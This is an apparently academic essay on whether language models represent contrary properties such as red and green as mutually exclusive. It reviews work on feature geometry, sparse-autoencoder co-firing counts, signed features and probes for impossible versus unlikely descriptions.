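The more directions there are, the less far apart they can all be. If k directions of length one have the same cosine c between every two of them, the squared length of their sum is k + k(k − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c can't be lower than −1/(k − 1). That limit is −1 for two directions, −0.5 for three and −0.1 for eleven, the usual count of basic colour terms in English. At the limit, the directions point from the centre of a regular simplex to its corners, with one corner for each value. The simplex is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four.

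In a simplex, every value of a determinable such as colour is equally far from every other, and none is a mixture of the rest. This seems a natural picture of a determinable, but it does little to stop a model from representing two values at once. If a model adds unit-length directions for red and green and then measures the sum along the red direction, it gets 1 + c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

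| Arrangement | Angle between red and green | Red, when both are present |
|---|---|---|
| opposite directions | 180° | 0 |
| simplex with three corners | 120° | 0.5 |
| simplex with eleven corners | 96° | 0.9 |
| right angles | 90° | 1 |

With eleven colours, the simplex can represent "red and green" almost as clearly as an arrangement at right angles can. The two arrangements are also hard to tell apart in practice, because the angles between colours differ by only six degrees.

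Elhage and colleagues found simplices in their toy networks too. Three independent features that are equally rare and equally important form an equilateral triangle in two dimensions. A simplex uses one dimension fewer than it has features, and fails to encode only the case where all the features are equally present at once. Training produces this arrangement because it saves space, whatever the features stand for.

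### Months exclude each other but occur together

The features in these toy networks were properties of an imaginary input, but language models learn from words. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They divided Wikipedia articles into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 frequent words each block contained, ignoring order and repetition. This record, called a bag of words, is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros. A network then had to compress the list into a much shorter one, for example 1,000 numbers, and recover the original from it.

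Months are a good test case because they are contraries, since no day is in both January and February. The network arranged the twelve months in a circle in calendar order, with neighbouring months close together. This matches how months occur in text, where a passage that mentions January is more likely to mention February or December than August. If exclusion produced opposite directions, we might expect January and February to point in opposite directions.

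The overlap between directions was useful here, although it was a drawback in the earlier toy networks. "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of "December" in a passage helped the network recover "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

Even if a network represents contrary properties as opposite directions, it need not do the same for the words that name them. A patch can't be both red and green, so a network that stored facts about patches might well give the two colours opposite signs. But passages often mention both colours, which favours placing them close together. A direction in a language model could correspond to facts about patches, facts about passages, or some mixture, and we can't tell which from the angle alone.

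The arrangement also depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues generated artificial data for twelve features whose correlations ran in a circle, like those of the months, and varied only the network's size. With fewer than six dimensions, the network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs. With twelve, it gave each feature a direction at right angles to all the others. The same data can thus produce three of the arrangements, so finding one of them reveals something about the network's capacity, but not necessarily about the features.

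Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle mathematically. They started from word2vec, a program from 2013 that gives each word a list of numbers based on which words appear near it. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. The relevant quantity is

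M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

M is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, −2 if they never do, and about 0.67 if they do so twice as often as chance predicts. Given enough dimensions and some assumptions about M, the dot product of two words' vectors equals M. So if "red" and "green" appear together more often than chance predicts, the angle between their vectors is less than 90 degrees.

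The value of M for a pair of months depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are. Karkada and colleagues proved that when this holds for words that form a cycle, the main axes of the words' positions are sine and cosine waves around the cycle, and the two largest waves place the words on a circle. They found the same shape in the activations of a large language model.

They then removed every sentence that contained two months and recomputed the positions. At moderate numbers of dimensions, the circle hardly changed, because many other words vary with the time of year and were enough to put each month in its place. The result counts against reading the geometry as a record of either disjoint usage or exclusion.

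### Features that code presence and features that code a value

Some circles have a different origin. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there ("this word is 'cat'"), from value-coding features, which give a quantity, such as a latitude or an angle. In a bag of words, each of the twelve months is a separate presence-coding feature, while a city's position on a map consists of two quantities, latitude and longitude, each with many possible values.

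To study value coding, they trained small networks on two tasks. In one, the network received two of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and had to give the direction from one to the other, such as north-west. The other was modular addition, or adding numbers as on a clock face. No pair of cities or numbers appeared more than once, so there were no correlations that could produce a map or a circle. The networks still arranged the cities in a map and the numbers in a circle, because coordinates and angles made the tasks easy. A probe trained on some of the cities placed the others correctly on a map of the country.

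Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of the networks' internal lists of numbers to see which mattered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What they kept | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 97.9 | 100 |
| only the value-coding part | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| everything except the value-coding part | 22.4 | 3.1 |

The value-coding part took up less than a tenth of the dimensions, but the networks could do almost nothing without it. This is better evidence than a picture of a circle, because it shows that the networks used the coordinates.

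Of the arrangements described so far, value coding comes closest to a single slot for colour. In a network that uses value coding, Denver has only one latitude because its list of numbers has only one value along the latitude direction. If a language model stored a surface's colour as a position on a map of colours, the surface would have only one colour for the same reason.

But a value code can't express the forbidden combination either. On an ordinary colour wheel, red is at 0 degrees and green is at 120 degrees. Their average is at 60 degrees and half as far from the centre, which is a dull yellow. A model that combined red and green in this way would represent a dull yellow surface, not an impossible one that is both red and green.

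A stronger test of the single slot would compare colours with tastes. Food can be both sweet and sour, so a model that had learned which properties exclude each other should have a separate value for each taste, and both values could be high at once. If red and green shared a value but sweet and sour did not, and removing the shared value impaired the model's inferences about colour, a general tendency to treat adjectives of the same kind as mutually exclusive would not explain the results.

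### Categories as shapes

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known geometric account of categories in large models. It covers only the last step of a model's calculation, which multiplies the final activation by a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary to get that word's score.

They define the vector for "animal" (a direction with a length) as one that, when added to the activation, makes animal words more probable without changing the relative probabilities of, say, mammal and bird words. They prove that in suitable coordinates this vector has the same dot product with the vector of every animal word, and zero with that of any other word. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, is then represented by the solid shape with those four vectors as its corners.

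The shape is a simplex if a further condition holds. *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a summary of the same work by Park, Choe and colleagues, states the condition in terms of probabilities: for any way of dividing probability among the values, some activation must give each value its share. This condition concerns which words can come next, so compatible properties could meet it too. A model can divide the probability of the next word among "sweet", "sour" and "salty" in any proportion, even though a sauce can be all three at once.

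Park and colleagues also build exclusion into their definition of a category, which they treat as a variable that takes one value at a time. The values concern the next word, so if that word is "owl", it is not also "trout". Even a perfect simplex would therefore not be evidence that the model represents being a bird as excluding being a fish.

In this account, concepts that can vary freely, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it names, are at right angles. The step from bird to fish is also at right angles to the vector for animal, since changing one kind of animal for another leaves it an animal. The same would hold for a determinable such as colour and its determinates, such as red and green, because a red door repainted green is still coloured. Park and colleagues tested these predictions on the models Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a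 database that sorts words into kinds and subkinds, and found a good match.

The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that almost anything would show the same geometry. The same code also found simplices and right angles in five categories filled with random objects, and even when the trained numbers for the words were replaced with random ones. Joy and sadness, which we might expect to point in opposite directions, came out at right angles.

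Points placed at random would almost certainly form simplices too. Four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which is extremely unlikely in the Gemma model's 2,048-dimensional space. Right angles are nearly as easy to get by chance. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.02 for n = 2,048, which is within about a degree of a right angle. Park and colleagues also rescale the space so that the words spread out evenly in all directions, which pushes the angles closer to 90 degrees.

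The post illustrates the point about hierarchies with the letters a to f. It gives them vectors of length one, all at right angles to one another. It calls a, b and c "bleggs" and represents that category by the average of their vectors. The dot product of this average with the vector for a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The step from "blegg" to a is therefore at right angles to "blegg", as the account predicts for animal and mammal, even though "blegg" is a made-up category.

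In a conference talk, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compared the real concept vectors with shuffled ones. Cosines between the real vectors followed the distances in WordNet, while those between the shuffled vectors did not. But bleggs would give the same result. The cosine between the letter "a" and its own category is 0.58, and the cosine between "a" and the category of the other three letters is 0. The comparison confirms that the researchers assigned the right words to each category, which nobody doubted.

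### Similar shapes from counting words

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation that works even if the patterns are real. They assume that how often two words appear near each other, adjusted for how common each word is, depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet and falls with each step. They checked this assumption against text and found that it holds well on average.

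Their theorem concerns the axes along which the words' word2vec positions vary most. Apart from axes that only reflect how general a word is, the strongest axis has one main branch of the tree on its positive side and the other on its negative side. Progressively weaker axes split those branches into smaller and smaller ones. The proof uses the symmetry of a regular tree, in which swapping the two branches below any point leaves all the distances the same. We can therefore choose the axes so that each one either reflects only how general a word is or contrasts the two branches below a single point, with every word outside those branches at zero.

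For example, with the four words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to their data gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for words two steps apart, such as bird and fish, and 0.014 for words four steps apart, such as bird and flower. The axis that separates plants from animals has a strength of 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014, or about 2.11. The axis that separates birds from fish has a strength of 1.967 − 0.166, or about 1.80, so it comes later.

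From the same figures, the cosine between "bird" and "fish" is 0.166/1.967, or 0.08, and between "bird" and "flower" it is 0.01. Contraries in the same family are slightly closer to each other than to anything else, but all the pairs are nearly at right angles. "Bird" and "fish" have opposite signs on one axis only because they are on different branches of the taxonomy. If a taxonomy listed poets and bankers as two kinds of person, and the words fitted the assumption, "poet" and "banker" would also have opposite signs, even though one person can be both.

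Nava and Wyart found the predicted axes in word2vec across many parts of WordNet, and in the word vectors of Gemma 2B. They then computed Park and colleagues' angles using positions derived only from the fitted curve. The angle for the step from a general concept to a more specific one was again close to a right angle, but not exactly one.

A procedure that only counts neighbouring words produces much the same shape, so the shape is not evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for categories. Gemma could still have one. The theorem covers word2vec, not the training of large models, and Nava and Wyart left out words with several meanings, which a model has to interpret from context. They conclude that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The first half is fair, but the second goes beyond their evidence, because word counts could be enough to produce the shape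 without being its only cause in Gemma. The theorem also doesn't establish whether adding the vector for "animal" changes probabilities in the way Park and colleagues require.

Context changes how models represent concepts, which is one reason to expect these representations to reflect more than word counts. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about a thousand words in different prompts, such as one about a concept's perceptual properties, and measured how the activations shifted in models from six families. The shift differed from word to word, with no single direction accounting for more than 15 percent of the variation, but much of the pattern was shared across models. The models also represented the concepts themselves in similar ways. This similarity did not reduce to co-occurrence, and it collapsed when Hu and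 colleagues scrambled the context.

They did not study contraries, but their method suggests looking at representations that change with context instead of the fixed positions of words. A test for exclusion has to examine how the model treats "green" after a text has called the ball red, and a word's fixed position can't show this because it is the same in every sentence.

### Colour words and the space of colours

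Colour allows a comparison that months and animals don't, because psychologists have measured how similar colours look. The CIELAB colour space gives each colour coordinates for its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Distances between colours in this space roughly match the differences people see.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this space with the activations of three early language models, including BERT. They used a survey in which 51 Americans had named 330 colour samples, and placed red at the average position of the samples called "red". For the models, they put each colour word into the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the resulting activations.

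The study ranked all pairs of the 18 most common colour words by similarity in each space. The rankings agreed somewhat, with a correlation of up to 0.24 for BERT, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. fastText, a descendant of word2vec, reached 0.23, and plain counts of neighbouring words reached 0.11 to 0.17. So text carries information about which colours look alike, and a program that only counts neighbouring words can recover much of it.

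Newer and larger models do not reproduce the space much more faithfully. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) measured how well the similarities between colour descriptions matched CIELAB at every layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In samples of 122 English descriptions, five text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26 at their best layer, which was usually among the earliest, and between 0.08 and 0.17 at the last layer. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched three to four times better at their best layer than those without one, such as "dull teal". *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) likewise reports that such structure appears only temporarily.

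A model's space can contain a lot of usable information even when the overall match is weak. For example, a probe on the sixth layer of Mistral-7B classified colours as warm or cool with 96.7 percent accuracy.

Even a perfect copy of the colour space would not amount to knowledge of exclusion, however, because similarity and exclusion vary independently.

| Pair | Similar? | Can one surface be both all over? |
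|---|---|---|
| scarlet and red | yes | yes |
| red and orange | yes | no |
| red and green | no | no |
| red and smooth | no | yes |

No cutoff in distance separates the pairs that exclude each other from those that don't. Exclusion also has no degrees. Red is much closer to orange than to green, but a surface that is red all over can't be orange any more than it can be green. Red and blue exclude each other as strictly as red and green do, although only red and green lie at opposite ends of an axis of CIELAB.

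Shades of a single colour can also lie close together in a model's space even though they exclude one another. In models that handle images as well as text, hues form a circle, but *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that the circle is distorted, with the hues that English speakers call "green" bunched together. Lime and emerald, for example, are close together in such a space, although no patch is uniformly both.

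These studies could not show whether a model gives each surface only one position in its colour space, which is the question that matters for exclusion. Every sentence in Abdou and colleagues' experiment names one colour, and every description in Loyola and colleagues' data belongs to one colour sample. To test for exclusion, a researcher would have to describe a plain wall and a striped flag to the model, each as having two colours at once, and check whether its activations represent the colours differently for the wall than for the flag.

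## Features that never fire together

If a model has one feature for red and another for green, an obvious test for exclusion is whether both are ever active at once. Researchers usually look for such features in the dictionary of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. A feature fires at a word position if the autoencoder gives it a value above zero there. But two features can fail to fire together for many reasons, some of which come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

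### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A researcher first records the activations at one layer while the model reads a large amount of text. For each activation x, the autoencoder computes a list z of feature values, none of them negative. It multiplies each value by that feature's direction, then adds up the results and a constant b. If the columns of a matrix W are the directions, each of length one, training minimises the average of

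‖Wz + b − x‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature values, so the second term penalises the use of many features, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses this version. Another common design, Top-K, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values at each position.

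In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of five designs on 500 million words and word fragments. Each activation at the layer they chose in Llama 3.1 8B had 4,096 numbers, and each dictionary had 32,768 or 65,536 features. One typical setting allowed 64 features to fire at a time.

### Counting joint firings

Suppose the "red" and "green" features each fire at 1 percent of a million word positions. If they were independent, we would expect them to fire together at 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 positions, and we would almost never see zero by chance. But if each fired at only 0.01 percent of positions, the expected number would be 0.01, so we would almost always see zero even if the features were independent. We would need a billion positions to expect even ten joint firings.

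*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses an equivalent measure, the share of one feature's firings at which a second feature also fires. In the first example, this share would be 1 percent if the two features fired independently.

Some autoencoders need an adjustment before we can count how often their features fire together. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of positions, so whether the "red" feature fires at one word depends on the other words in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) solves this by giving each feature a fixed threshold, set so that the feature fires about as often as before.

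A more basic problem is that an autoencoder processes one word position at a time, whereas colours belong to objects. In "The red ball is beside the green box", the "red" feature may fire only at "red" and the "green" feature only at "green", so their joint count is zero. The same can happen with "red" and "round" in "The ball is red and round", although a ball can be both.

Researchers therefore need to count, for each described object, whether both features fire. They could write short texts about one object each, such as "The ball is red all over and smooth. It", and record which features are active at "It", when the model has read the whole description. They would then need to compare the count for red and green with the count for a compatible pair, such as red and smooth, whose features individually fire as often as those for red and green. If the features for red and smooth never fire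 together either, a count of zero for red and green is not evidence of exclusion.

### Compatible properties that the autoencoder separates

The pressure to use few features can stop even the features for compatible properties from firing together. Suppose the activation for a red, round ball is the sum of a "red" direction and a "round" direction, which are at right angles and each have length one. If the autoencoder uses both features, each has the value 1, and the values sum to 2. A single "red and round" feature that points midway between them reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The smaller total incurs a smaller penalty, so if the dictionary has room for the combined feature, training favours it, and "red" and "round" don't fire together even on a ball that is both.

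Dorrell shows that a wide enough dictionary has an optimal solution with a separate feature for each activation, so that no two features ever fire together. Real dictionaries are much smaller, but something similar happens when one property entails another. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" feature would fire only when "dog" did. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain such a pair. Training may replace "dog" with features for particular breeds, or it may keep "dog" but leave it inactive on labradors. In the second case, "dog" and "labrador" never fire together. The same could happen with "red" and "scarlet", so the fact that two features never fire together doesn't rule out that one property entails the other.

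Dorrell's proof concerns an ideal dictionary, but at least one real autoencoder behaved as it predicts. In an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, none of the about 14 million pairs among 3,700 features violated the condition on English web text like that used in training. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words, which are rare in English, fired widely on French text, including every time a feature for words like "as" fired. How features fire together therefore depends on the text as well as on the model, and two features that never fire together in one collection of text may do so in another.

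Other autoencoder designs can also keep features from firing together. In a Top-K autoencoder, only the k highest-scoring features fire, so "green" can have a positive score and still not fire. The design in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects features one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left over. Its dictionary can contain two nearly parallel features as long as they don't fire on the same input, so "crimson" and "red" might never fire together just because they are so similar. Properties that always occur together are a different problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can't reliably separate them without further assumptions, so there may not be two features to count.

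### One quantity split into two halves

Because feature values can't be negative, an autoencoder may need two features with opposite directions to represent a single quantity. Suppose a model stores a text's formality as one number. One feature could represent how far the text is above some midpoint, and the other how far below. If each fires at 40 percent of a million positions, they would fire together at about 160,000 positions if they were independent, but in an optimal autoencoder they never do. Firing both would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, since their contributions would partly cancel.

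According to Dorrell, Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders for the model Gemma 2 learn features that fire at 10 to 50 percent of positions and come in opposite pairs. The pairs disappear in an autoencoder design that allows negative values.

Dorrell explains why there are two features, and why neither fires more than half the time. When the penalty is weak, the feature values measure distances from b, and the sum of these distances is smallest when b is the median. If a quantity takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, the median is 2. The distances from 2 sum to 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6, while the distances from 0 sum to 10. Measuring distances both above and below 2 takes two features. If the values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the median is 0, and one feature is enough. So a quantity gets two features if it is above its minimum more than half the time.

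If the quantity were temperature, the two halves might correspond to hot and cold, which are contraries. But the count would be zero for any quantity split this way, because no number is both above and below the same midpoint.

### Opposite ends of a signed feature

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) avoid this duplication in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by allowing a feature to be positive, negative or zero. One direction can then represent "pressure too high" when its value is positive and "pressure too low" when it is negative, and it doesn't fire when the value is near zero. If half of 32,768 ordinary features came in exact opposite pairs, 24,576 signed features could replace them all. In tests on two models with one and three billion parameters, 16,384 signed features reconstructed the activations about as well as 32,768 ordinary ones.

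A signed feature can't be positive and negative at the same position, so its two ends exclude each other by design. If models tended to put contraries at opposite ends of an axis, we would expect the ends of these features to have opposed meanings.

Wieciech and colleagues tested this with a blinded audit of 150 features that took both positive and negative values. For each feature, two language models received two unlabeled sets of twelve passages, one where the feature was positive and one where it was negative. They described each set and then judged how the two sets were related. The judges reached a consensus on 135 features and judged the two ends opposed in only two of them (1.5 percent). One of these contrasted concrete, countable plural nouns with abstract ones. Most features had unrelated ends, at about the same rate as pairs chosen at random.

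| What the judges compared | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| the two ends of a signed feature | 64% |
| the two ends of a signed feature in another design | 59% |
| two ordinary features with nearly opposite directions | 63% |
| ends of different features, paired at random | 65% |

The true rate of opposition may be somewhat higher than 1.5 percent, because the judges agreed only moderately and both could make at least partial sense of both ends for only 36 percent of the features. But they correctly classified all four clear opposites that the researchers had included as a check, so they are unlikely to have missed most real oppositions.

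The result also fits how training works. If two features never occur together and the cosine of the angle between them is c, putting them on one axis loses an average of (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites and one half for features at right angles, and it depends only on the angle, not on what the features mean. A small dictionary may also pair features that don't point in opposite directions, because this saves space despite the larger loss. In one case that the researchers had picked out before the audit, the positive end of the axis responded to text about an education-reform group called Parent Revolution, and the negative end to text about media that Rupert Murdoch owned.

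Yet these axes do affect the model's predictions. When Wieciech and colleagues pushed a signed feature up and then down, the two pushes had nearly opposite effects on next-word probabilities, with an average score of 0.83, where 1 means exactly opposite. Two ordinary features with nearly opposite directions scored between −0.38 and −0.71, so pushing one had partly similar effects to pushing the other. An axis can therefore work in both directions even if its ends are not contraries, but pointing in opposite directions is not enough to make two features work as one axis.

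### Features that match but never fire

A joint count can also be zero because one of the features doesn't fire even when its property is present. A researcher who identifies features by their directions alone can easily miss this.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied this in a small artificial network like those of Elhage and colleagues. The network compressed 32 features into eight numbers and preserved 22 of them well. Some of these 22 formed opposite pairs, as expected when a network has to save space. For example, the cosine between the directions of features 1 and 8 was −0.9998.

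Bal then trained an autoencoder with 128 features on the eight numbers, and it learned a single direction for features 1 and 8. By the usual test, which ignores sign, this direction matched feature 8 almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.9997. But it fired on every sample that contained only feature 1 and on none of 500 samples that contained only feature 8. Removing the direction therefore had no effect on feature 8, but forcing it to a negative value raised feature 8 in the network's output 310 times as much as it moved the average other feature.

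This is a useful counterexample because features 1 and 8 don't exclude each other. Bal made each feature present in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, so the two should occur together about 2,500 times in a million. A researcher who treated the two signs of the shared direction as two features would never count them as occurring together.

It is less clear how common such matches are. In the well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 matched features never fired. Bal's main figure, 77 percent, comes from a badly trained one, where 17 of 22 never fired. He describes those 17 as meeting the usual standard, a cosine of at least 0.90, but only one did. When he repeated the experiment with stricter control of the computation, 18 features met the standard and 3 of them never fired. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, he tested 83 concepts against a lower standard of 0.5. Seven passed,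 and one of those never fired.

These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate for large models, but they do support checking that the "green" feature fires on an object the text describes only as green before counting how often it fires with "red". If it doesn't, its joint count with "smooth" will be zero too.

### Colours spread over many features

There may also be no single "red" feature. Bhalla and colleagues studied concepts whose values form a continuous curve or surface in a model's activation space, which they call concept manifolds. They used about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color", each containing a six-character code for a screen colour. The activations formed a curved surface, with hue varying around it and lightness varying along another dimension.

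An autoencoder could represent this surface with a few features that fire for every colour, in proportions that give the colour's position. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The autoencoder could instead use a different feature for each patch of the surface, which they call shattering. The autoencoders they trained fell between the two, with many features covering overlapping regions. Among the features that represented calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade, so 1997 might activate one feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1990s.

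We can infer different things from a joint count depending on how the features cover the surface. If the same three features fire for both red and green, in different proportions, they will fire together all the time, even if the model treats the colours as exclusive. If red and green have separate patches, their features will rarely fire together, but the model may treat the colours as no more exclusive than in the first case.

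To find which features belong to one surface, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model from physics, the Ising model. It gives each pair of features a coupling, which is positive if they fire together more than their separate frequencies predict and negative if they do so less, after allowing for all the other features. With only two features, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln[(both × neither) / (only the first × only the second)],

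where each term is a number of positions. In the earlier example, with 100 joint firings in a million, this is ¼ ln[(100 × 980,100) / (9,900 × 9,900)] = 0. With only one joint firing, it is about −1.16, and as the number of joint firings goes to zero it falls without limit.

The researchers write that shattering leads to "strong negative couplings that encode mutual exclusion". This accurately describes the features, which seldom fire together. But a negative coupling would also arise between the features for "solid gold" and "a mile wide" if writers never applied both to one sphere, even though the two properties are compatible. Each colour prompt contains a single code, so it could not show how the model treats one surface with two colours.

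The couplings do seem useful for finding families of properties. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperatures and compared five measures of how closely the features were related. The couplings and the rates of joint firing separated the families most clearly, while the angles between directions did not. A method like this might show that red and green are values of one determinable. Sweet and sour would then be a good comparison. If their features belonged to one family but had a positive coupling, while those for red and green had a negative one, the autoencoder would not simply be keeping apart all values of the same kind.

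### Concepts as sets of examples

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as the set of data points to which it applies, which philosophers call its extension. They point out that this matches practice, since researchers usually label a feature by looking at the examples on which it fires. A feature has learned a concept to the extent that those examples match the concept's extension.

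In this framework, two concepts can exclude each other only in the sense that their sets don't overlap. But the set of solid gold spheres doesn't overlap with the set of spheres a mile wide either, even though a solid gold sphere could be that wide. The sets can therefore represent that nothing has both properties, but not that having both is impossible.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between separating a concept from other examples in the data and approximating it across the whole space of activations, including regions that contain no data. Red and green might exclude each other in a stronger sense if their features can't fire together anywhere in that space.

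However, this test gives the wrong results for an ordinary autoencoder. Each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, where w·x + b is greater than zero for some vector w and number b. Two such regions overlap unless their boundaries are parallel and the regions face away from each other. So even if the model treated red and green as strictly exclusive, the "red" and "green" features could both fire at some point in the space unless they were exact opposites. And features that are exact opposites may never fire together even if their properties are compatible, like the independent features in Bal's network.

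Flat boundaries also mean that a contrary may not have a feature of its own. Zhang and colleagues prove that one feature can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can pass between them. If temperatures lie along a line, one feature can pick out hot and another cold, but picking out lukewarm, which lies between them, takes two features that fire together, such as "warmer than cold" and "cooler than hot". An autoencoder can thus represent one of several contraries with features that fire together, so a researcher would need to compare combinations of features instead of single ones.

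A better way to test for exclusion is to include texts about imagined situations. In a story about a distant civilisation that casts a gold ball a mile wide, the features for "gold" and "a mile wide" can both be active for one object. If, across many such stories, these two features were sometimes active for the same object but those for "red" and "green" never were, this would be better evidence of exclusion than any count from factual text.

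Such evidence would still not be conclusive, because a text can also state that a wall is red all over and green all over. Both features may well fire when the model reads that sentence, but this would show only that the model had represented both colours, not that it treated them as compatible. If one of the features did not fire, the model might have treated the colours as incompatible, or the autoencoder might have failed to capture one of them.

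Knowing which features fire, and how often, isn't enough to tell whether a model represents two properties as excluding each other or only as not used together. A researcher also has to examine what the model does when the features fire together. For example, they could check whether "red" and "green" firing for one object leads the model to call the description impossible, while "solid gold" and "a mile wide" firing together does not.

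## Whether models tell the impossible from the unlikely

An alternative to counting features is to train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether a description is possible. Probes are easy to train and often accurate, but what their accuracy shows about exclusion depends on which kinds of description they are trained to distinguish.

### What a probe should decide

Suppose a model reads thousands of sentences such as "The ball is red", each with one of eleven colours, and a probe learns to predict the colour from the model's activation at the full stop. The probe gives each colour a score and picks the highest, so it can never pick two, even when the model reads "The wall is red all over and green all over". But a probe that had to choose between "red", "round" and "heavy" would also pick only one, even though a ball can be all three. The exclusion comes from the format of the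 answer, which allows only one choice, much as the softmax function makes possible next words compete for probability.

Eleven separate yes-or-no probes, one for each colour, would not have this flaw. But positive results from both the "red" and "green" probes would not show that the model treats the colours as compatible, and neither would two features firing together.

A more useful probe classifies whole descriptions as possible or impossible. It should reject "The wall is red all over and green all over" and accept "The wall is red all over and smooth all over". The researcher has to test it on descriptions it was not trained on, because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 4,000 training sentences, even a random one.

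Even if the probe classifies new sentences about colour correctly, it may have learned only that two colour words with "all over" mean "impossible". A stricter test is to train the probe on colour and test it on shape. If it classifies "The tabletop is perfectly square and perfectly round" as impossible, the model's activations probably mark impossible colours and impossible shapes in a similar way.

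*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applies a test of this kind to mathematical concepts, leaving a whole mathematical structure out of the probe's training. A probe given word counts instead of activations scored 0.58 when one instance was left out, but only 0.20 when a whole structure was. Word statistics that help within a family the probe was trained on may therefore be useless in a new one.

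Even a probe that passed the test on shapes might only be detecting unusual descriptions, since smooth red walls are common and walls that are red and green all over are unheard of. To rule this out, a test would also have to check that the probe accepts the gold sphere a mile wide, which is unheard of but possible. Nobody seems to have run such a test on contraries, but several groups have studied whether models distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones.

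### Four modal categories

*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) examines how people and language models sort descriptions of events into four modal categories. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the categories with ways of chilling a drink.

| Modal category | Chilling a drink using … | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| probable | ice | possible and commonplace |
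| improbable | snow | possible but not commonplace |
| impossible | fire | breaks a law of nature |
| inconceivable | yesterday | the wrong kind of thing for the role |

Unlike an impossible event, which might happen in a world with different laws, an inconceivable event could not happen in any world, because the sentence describing it contains a conceptual mistake. For example, yesterday isn't something anyone could use on a drink.

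People easily distinguished the impossible descriptions from the inconceivable ones. But when Hu, Sosa and Ullman asked how likely the events were, people rated both kinds close to zero and did not distinguish between them. The difference people recognise is therefore not just one of likelihood. The same is true of the difference between the gold sphere and the red and green wall, since we expect to meet neither.

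Language models also assigned different probabilities to sentences in different categories, with inconceivable descriptions generally the least probable. Rarity in text does not fully explain this, since the researchers estimated that sentences in all four categories occur about equally often. But these are average differences, so the models could still be wrong about many particular sentences. A gradual fall in probability could also reflect how strange the described events are, rather than a boundary between what can and cannot happen.

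### Related words make impossible sentences more probable

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested sentence probability on harder cases, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. A model was correct if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. One set began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and had five endings.

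| Ending | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the rest of the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

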